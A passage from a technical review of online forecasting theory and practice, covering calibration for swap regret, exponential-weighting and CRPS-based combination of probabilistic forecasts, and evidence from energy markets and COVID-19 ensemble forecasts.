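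A suitable distribution always exists. If the forecaster knew the mean outcome in advance, forecasting it would keep the weighted sum from rising on average. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who randomises can do essentially as well without knowing it. The weighting method then ensures that no single total grows much faster than the weighted sum. For an event that occurs in n_E rounds, the expected total bias in any coordinate is at most of order

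ln(2dMT) + √(n_E ln(2dMT)).

The number of outcomes, d, now appears only inside a logarithm, and rare events have smaller limits on their total bias than common ones. Suppose 1,000 planners, each with two possible actions, use forecasts for 50 cities over 10,000 rounds. For an action taken in half the rounds, the limit on average bias is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors. With a million planners, the limit is about 0.08. Computing time per round is polynomial in d, M and t.

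If a user's payoff is linear in the outcome, forecasts that are unbiased over the rounds in which the user takes each action give low swap regret. Over the rounds in which the user takes action a, such forecasts give the right average payoff for a and for every alternative. Action a had the highest forecast payoff in each of those rounds, so it was at least as good as any alternative on average. With k actions, total swap regret is of order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors. If the payoff depends on whether it rains in two cities on the same day, the forecast vector must include that joint event as an extra entry.

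Some users have far too many actions to list, such as a driver who may have millions of routes through a road network. Noarov and colleagues need only one event for each road, "the chosen route includes this road", plus one event that covers every round. These events ensure low regret against every fixed route, but not low swap regret.

### When the forecaster doesn't know the users

A public forecaster can't list the decisions of every user. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives simultaneous guarantees for all users with k actions, whatever their payoffs. With two outcomes, the forecasts for which one action is best form a polygon. The k polygons can be split into a total number of triangles proportional to k, so the forecaster only has to be unbiased on every possible triangle of grid points. Swap regret is of order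 √(kT ln T), and the computing time is polynomial in T.

In higher dimensions, the forecaster can control the total bias for every way k actions could divide up the grid. The forecaster must know an upper limit on k, and swap regret is then of order d√(kT ln T). For 50 cities and two actions, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 8 million rounds, ignoring constants. This is far fewer rounds than full calibration needs, but the method is impossible to run at this size because it must consider roughly T^{kd²} possible divisions, which is 10^{15,000} after only 1,000 rounds.

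The dependence on k is probably unavoidable. Rivkin and colleagues construct a user with so many actions that almost any calibration error leads to swap regret. A swap regret bound that held for every k and grew no faster than T^(1−c), for some fixed c > 0, would therefore imply a breakthrough in full calibration.

### Measuring calibration from a sample

Even for a single yes-or-no outcome, a record of past forecasts may not show how well calibrated the forecaster is. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example in which each forecast is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3, and the event happens with exactly that probability. The forecasts are perfect, but because none repeats, one could replace each with its own outcome in hindsight. This lowers the squared error by at least 1/9 per round, however long the record is.

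Therefore, no measure can both limit the swap regret of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and tend to zero on samples from a perfect forecaster. Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by having users round the probabilities before acting, so that many rounds share the same rounded forecast and chance errors can cancel. With ordinary rounding, the best balance for 1,000 rounds is about ten bins, and a perfect forecaster still has a measured error of order 0.1.

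Their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, uses a softer form of rounding and limits swap regret for every decision with bounded payoffs, if users respond in the prescribed way. Its sampling error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. But it assumes independent samples and applies only to a single yes-or-no outcome. Rounding vectors in the same way would again require a grid, with 10²⁰ combinations for twenty cities and ten bins each.

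## How are the distributions of several forecasters combined online?

The usual method averages the forecasts, giving each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up. On any sequence of outcomes, the combination loses little more than the individual forecaster that turns out best. With short records, however, equal weights or a median often do just as well.

### Exponential weighting

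Suppose K forecasters each report a quantile at level q, and L_k is forecaster k's total pinball loss so far. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the K reports, with weights proportional to e^{−ηL_k}. A larger step size η makes the weights change faster in response to losses.

Here are three rounds with two forecasters, A and B, at q = 0.9 and η = 0.1:

| Round | Weight on A | Forecast A | Forecast B | Combined | Outcome | Loss A | Loss B | Combined loss |
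|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 120 | 110.0 | 115 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 90 | 130 | 121.4 | 85 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 95 | 125 | 116.3 | 105 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Sum | | | | | | 23.0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The combination did much better than A but slightly worse than B, which gives it a regret of 2.3. Equal weights would have given a forecast of 110 every time and a total loss of only 7.5. The combination's loss was higher because the method had moved weight towards B just before a round in which A was better.

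To bound the regret, let W_t be the sum of e^{−ηL_k} over all forecasters after t rounds, so that W_0 = K. The ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is the weighted average of e^{−ηℓ_k}, where ℓ_k is forecaster k's loss in round t. If the forecasters' losses in a round are never more than M apart, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives

ln(W_t/W_{t−1}) ≤ −η Σ w_k ℓ_k + η²M²/8.

The pinball loss is convex, so the combined forecast loses at most Σ w_k ℓ_k. W_T is also at least e^{−ηL*}, where L* is the best forecaster's total loss. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

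Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηM²T/8,

and the best step size, √(8 ln K/T)/M, makes this M√(T ln K/2).

If forecasts and outcomes lie in a range of length D, then M is at most D · max(q, 1 − q). For D = 100, q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.53 per round with two forecasters and 1.67 with a thousand. The bound grows slowly with the number of forecasters, K, because K appears only inside a logarithm. The √T growth in regret is unavoidable, since the two-point adversary forces it even with just two forecasters, one always predicting 0 and the other always predicting D.

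The best weighted average of the forecasters can be much better than any one of them. If one is always 20 too low and another always 20 too high, their average is perfect. A small change to the algorithm lets it compete with every fixed weighted average. It replaces forecaster k's loss with g_t p_{k,t}, where p_{k,t} is that forecaster's report and g_t = 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q depends on whether the combined forecast p_t was a hit. After a miss, weight moves towards whoever forecast higher, and after a hit towards whoever forecast lower. The regret against an average with weights u_k is at most

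Σ_k u_k Σ_t g_t(p_t − p_{k,t}),

and the earlier proof limits each inner sum to M√(T ln K/2), so the same bound holds for the average.

### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

There are two ways to average whole distributions. One can average the forecasters' quantiles at each level, or average their probabilities at each threshold. The results can be very different. Suppose one forecast is normal with mean 0, the other is normal with mean 4, and both have standard deviation 1:

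| | Averaged quantiles | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | one peak, at 2 | two peaks, near 0 and 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 |
| 0.9-quantile | 3.28 | 4.84 |
| Chance of an outcome above 4 | 2.3% | 25% |
| CRPS if the outcome is 2 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 0 or 4 | 1.45 | 1.12 |

Averaging the quantiles of two forecasts keeps their spread and puts the result halfway between them. Averaging their probabilities adds their disagreement to the spread, so if each forecast has variance 1 and their means are 4 apart, the combined variance is 1 + 2² = 5. Neither combination can have a worse CRPS than the average of the two individual scores.

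Averaging probabilities makes sense if the forecasters have different scenarios in mind, such as an epidemic wave having peaked or not, and one of them is probably right. Averaging quantiles is better if the disagreement is mostly error that cancels out. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites evidence that averaging quantiles works better when the individual forecasts have large biases.

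If each forecast is already well calibrated, averaging probabilities makes the result too wide. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) averages quantiles for this reason, but the quantile average can also be too wide. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal quantities, and each forecaster sees one of them. Both correctly report a variance of 1. The midpoint of their means has an error variance of 0.5, but the quantile average has a variance of 1 and the probability average has an expected variance of 1.5.

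If the individual forecasts are too narrow, averaging their quantiles can leave the result too narrow, and the extra width from averaging probabilities may help. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that researchers have given conflicting advice about which to average, and suggests testing both methods on the data at hand. It also proposes a compromise between them. Epidemic hubs collect only quantiles, so averaging quantiles is the practical choice there.

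### Why whole distributions allow less regret

V'yugin and Trunov (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, proved that a forecaster who combines whole distributions can keep the CRPS regret against the best of K forecasters to

((b − a)/2) ln K,

where all outcomes lie between a and b. The bound doesn't grow with T. For eight forecasters and a range of 100, it is 104 in total, or about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

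The difference from a single quantile comes from how much a compromise can reduce the loss. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the outcome will be 0, another is certain that it will be 100, and one of them is right. The right one has a CRPS of 0 and the other has a CRPS of 100, for an average of 50. A forecast that gives each value a probability of one half has a CRPS of 25 whichever value occurs. A forecaster who must report only a median can say 50, but the pinball loss is then 25 whichever value occurs, the same as the average of the two forecasters' losses. This compromise therefore provides no saving to offset the loss incurred while learning which forecaster is better.

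The saving exists because the CRPS is an integral of squared errors of probabilities, and squared error is curved. For a yes-or-no event ω, equal to 0 or 1, and any weighted set of probability forecasts f_k, some single forecast f satisfies

e^{−2(f − ω)²} ≥ Σ w_k e^{−2(f_k − ω)²}

for both values of ω. A loss with this property is called mixable. With η = 2, the squared error of f is then at most −½ ln(W_t/W_{t−1}), without the extra term η²M²/8 that made the pinball regret grow. Adding up the rounds cancels everything except ½ ln K.

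V'yugin and Trunov divide the range from a to b into small steps and treat each threshold as a yes-or-no event. Hölder's inequality combines the thresholds, and the step size becomes 2/(b − a). The combined distribution is

F(z) = ½ − ¼ ln( Σ w_k e^{−2F_k(z)²} / Σ w_k e^{−2(1 − F_k(z))²} ).

A plain weighted average of the probabilities also works, but it requires a smaller step size, and its bound is four times as large. Averaging quantiles doesn't give this guarantee. In the example with 0 and 100, it would put all the probability on 50 and have a CRPS of 50.

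This guarantee is consistent with the √T lower bound for a single quantile because it bounds only the total regret over all levels. The regret at one level can still be of order √T if the regret at other levels offsets it.

Competing with the best fixed mixture of the forecasters' probabilities is harder, but the regret can still be logarithmic in T. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, treat every possible mixture as a forecaster in its own right and apply the same rule to all of them. Their regret bound is

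((b − a)(K − 1)/2) ln T

plus a constant that doesn't depend on T. With eight forecasters, a range of 100 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 3,200. The theorem requires an exact integral over all mixtures, which the practical version approximates with a random sample of them.

Dhanuka and colleagues use the method to combine AI weather models, none of which is consistently the best. They also train a neural network on the models' forecasts from 2019 to 2022 and include it as another forecaster. If the patterns it learned no longer hold, the online method can reduce the network's weight. They report improvements over existing methods in forecasting temperatures in India.

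### Weights that differ by quantile level

One forecaster may be good at the middle of the distribution and another at the tails. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, therefore average the forecasters' quantiles with separate weights at each level. The best separate weights in hindsight can't have a higher total loss than the best common weights. But with 99 levels there are 99 times as many weights to learn, so Berrisch and Ziel smooth the weights across neighbouring levels.

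Giving each quantile level its own weights can also make the combined quantiles cross, which doesn't happen with common weights if each forecaster's quantiles are in order. Berrisch and Ziel sort the combined quantiles to remove any crossings.

They learn the weights with Bernstein online aggregation (BOA), which comes from *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014). Let r_k = g_t(p_t − p_{k,t}), which is positive if moving the combined forecast towards forecaster k's would have reduced the loss, at least for a small move. In its basic form, BOA gives forecaster k a weight proportional to

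exp(η Σ r_k − η² Σ r_k²).

The second term penalises an erratic record. Suppose two forecasters each have Σ r_k = 10 after 100 rounds. One gained 0.1 every round, while the other alternated between gaining 2.1 and losing 1.9. With η = 0.1, the steady forecaster gets about 55 times the weight of the erratic one.

The full version also gives each forecaster its own step size η, the smaller of √(ln K/Σ r_k²) and half the inverse of the largest |r_k| so far, so nobody has to set η by hand.

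Berrisch and Ziel prove that the regret in expected loss against the best fixed weighted average is of order √(T log K), apart from a factor of log log T. If the density of the outcome stays above a positive constant over its whole range, the regret against the best single forecaster is only of order log K at each level, apart from a log log T term. This condition gives the expected loss the same curvature that leads to fast rates for random data, but an adversary can choose outcomes that remove the curvature.

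### Evidence from energy markets

Berrisch and Ziel tested their method on the daily price of European carbon emission allowances from 2013 to 2020. They combined five statistical models and scored the forecasts on 1,841 days. BOA with smoothed weights had a slightly lower CRPS than equal weights, an improvement about five times that of the best single model. Plain exponential weighting also did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

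Unrestricted weights fitted by quantile regression on the latest 30 days did far worse than equal weights, and even worse than simple exponential smoothing, one of the weak models in the set. When the weights had to be positive and add up to 1, the method roughly matched equal weights.

For electricity, Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, combined eight neural networks' forecasts of German prices for each of the next day's 24 hours. They smoothed the weights across hours as well as levels. The test covered 554 days up to the end of 2020. Scores are half the CRPS:

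| Method | Score | Change from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 1.374 | +6.1% |
| Exponential weighting, one weight per network | 1.319 | +1.8% |
| Equal weights | 1.295 | |
| BOA, one weight per network | 1.293 | −0.1% |
| BOA, separate weights by hour and level | 1.294 | −0.1% |
| The same, with forgetting | 1.286 | −0.7% |
| The same, with forgetting and smoothing | 1.285 | −0.8% |

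Averaging alone gave most of the benefit. Learning the weights added less than 1%, and nearly all of that came from forgetting, which gradually discounts old losses. The weights changed noticeably around March 2020, when Germany introduced strict COVID-19 measures. The improvement in the last row is statistically significant, but that row is the best of about fifty versions tested on the same data, so it probably overstates what a forecaster could have expected beforehand.

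Combining the forecasts didn't fix their coverage. At some hours, mostly at night, the share of prices inside the 50% or 90% interval differed significantly from that percentage, and it varied little between methods. A forecaster who needs correct coverage would have to recalibrate the combined quantiles. Berrisch and Ziel also cite a study in which a better CRPS raised trading profits by less than expected from the scores.

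Some forecasters are useful only under certain conditions. V'yugin and Trunov combined 21 models of hourly electricity load, using data from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. One model was trained on all the data, four on single seasons and sixteen on combinations of season and time of day. Each model had a confidence between 0 and 1, which fell to zero outside the conditions it was trained on. While a model's confidence is zero, the algorithm assigns it the combined forecast's loss, so a summer model's weight doesn't fall over the winter. The regret against each model, weighted by its confidence, is at most ((b − a)/2) ln 21, or about 1.5 times the range of outcomes, b − a. In the test, using the confidences improved the combined forecast, and the special mixing rule did slightly better than plain averaging of probabilities.

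### Trained and untrained epidemic ensembles

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub compared trained and untrained combinations during the pandemic. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained ensemble that chose ten forecasters each week by their weighted interval score (WIS) relative to other forecasters over the previous 12 weeks. It then applied exponential weighting to these scores, giving each forecaster a weight proportional to e^{−θ × relative WIS}, and chose θ each week to fit the recent data. The untrained ensemble took the median of all the forecasts at each quantile level.

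During development, the trained ensemble was better than the plain median for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the methods and scored new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. In US states, the trained ensemble was again better for deaths but much worse for cases, where its average WIS was about 2,400 higher. In Europe, it was worse for both.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so forecasters who used case data could anticipate when deaths would start to rise or fall, and the same few did well most of the time. Cases have no such reliable early signal. In July 2021, only one forecaster predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, and the trained ensemble increased its weight. A few weeks later, that forecaster was still predicting growth as the wave receded, and its score was the worst of all. Much the same happened with a different forecaster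 during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

The European failure may have had another cause. About half the forecasters covered only a few countries, so choosing the top ten left some countries with very few forecasts to combine.

Ray and colleagues found more consistent evidence for using the median rather than the mean. The two ensembles usually had similar scores, but the mean occasionally failed badly. If nine teams forecast 100 deaths and a software error makes the tenth forecast 10,000, the mean is 1,090 and the median is still 100. The hub switched to the median in July 2020 and moved to a trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021.

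For influenza and other seasonal diseases, Ray and colleagues report that equal weights have often performed about as well as trained ones, even with many years of data. A model's past record can quickly become misleading. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the Influpaint model ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in the 2023–24 US flu forecasting challenge. After its developers improved it, it ranked first of 36 the next season, although only 11th on relative WIS. Weights based on the first season would have given it almost no influence in the second.

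### Why short records favour equal weights

Equal weights often perform almost as well as the best weights, so estimating better ones takes a long record of past forecasts. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. Equal weights give a combined error variance of 0.625. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give 0.6, which is only 4% lower.

An error of e in the weights adds 2.5e² to the variance, so estimated weights are better than equal ones only if they are typically within 0.1 of the best weights. With normally distributed errors, weights estimated from n rounds are typically off by about 0.48/√n, so they take about 23 rounds to match equal weights. After 12 rounds, they give a variance of about 0.65, which is higher than with equal weights. With more forecasters there are more weights to estimate, and if the forecasters' errors are correlated,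 the correlations have to be estimated too.

The COVID-19 ensemble had data from 50 states in each of its 12 weeks, but a wave tends to cause similar errors in many states at once. The 600 state-weeks therefore contained much less information than 600 independent rounds.

The regret bounds show the same trade-off. Exponential weighting starts from equal weights, and a small change to the proof shows that the version based on g_t loses at most ηM²/8 more per round than equal weights. With M = 90 and η = 0.001, that is about 1. With the same η, however, the bound on regret against the best of ten forecasters includes a start-up term of (ln 10)/η, or about 2,300. Over 46 weeks, this is about 50 per week, so the bound does not guarantee a useful gain from learning the weights in that time. A larger η reduces the start-up term but allows a larger loss relative to equal weights.

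A compromise is to limit how far the weights can move. Ray and colleagues reran the past COVID-19 forecasts and capped each forecaster's weight. A cap of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases, mainly near the peaks. The hub adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022. V'yugin and Trunov instead redistribute 0.1% of the total weight equally among the forecasters after every round, so a forecaster with a bad past can recover quickly.

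Ray and colleagues think the most promising improvement is to let the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases. The ensemble could then give more weight to one forecaster while a wave is growing and to another near its peak. Similar methods for influenza were trained on several years of data, whereas a new epidemic may provide only a few waves.
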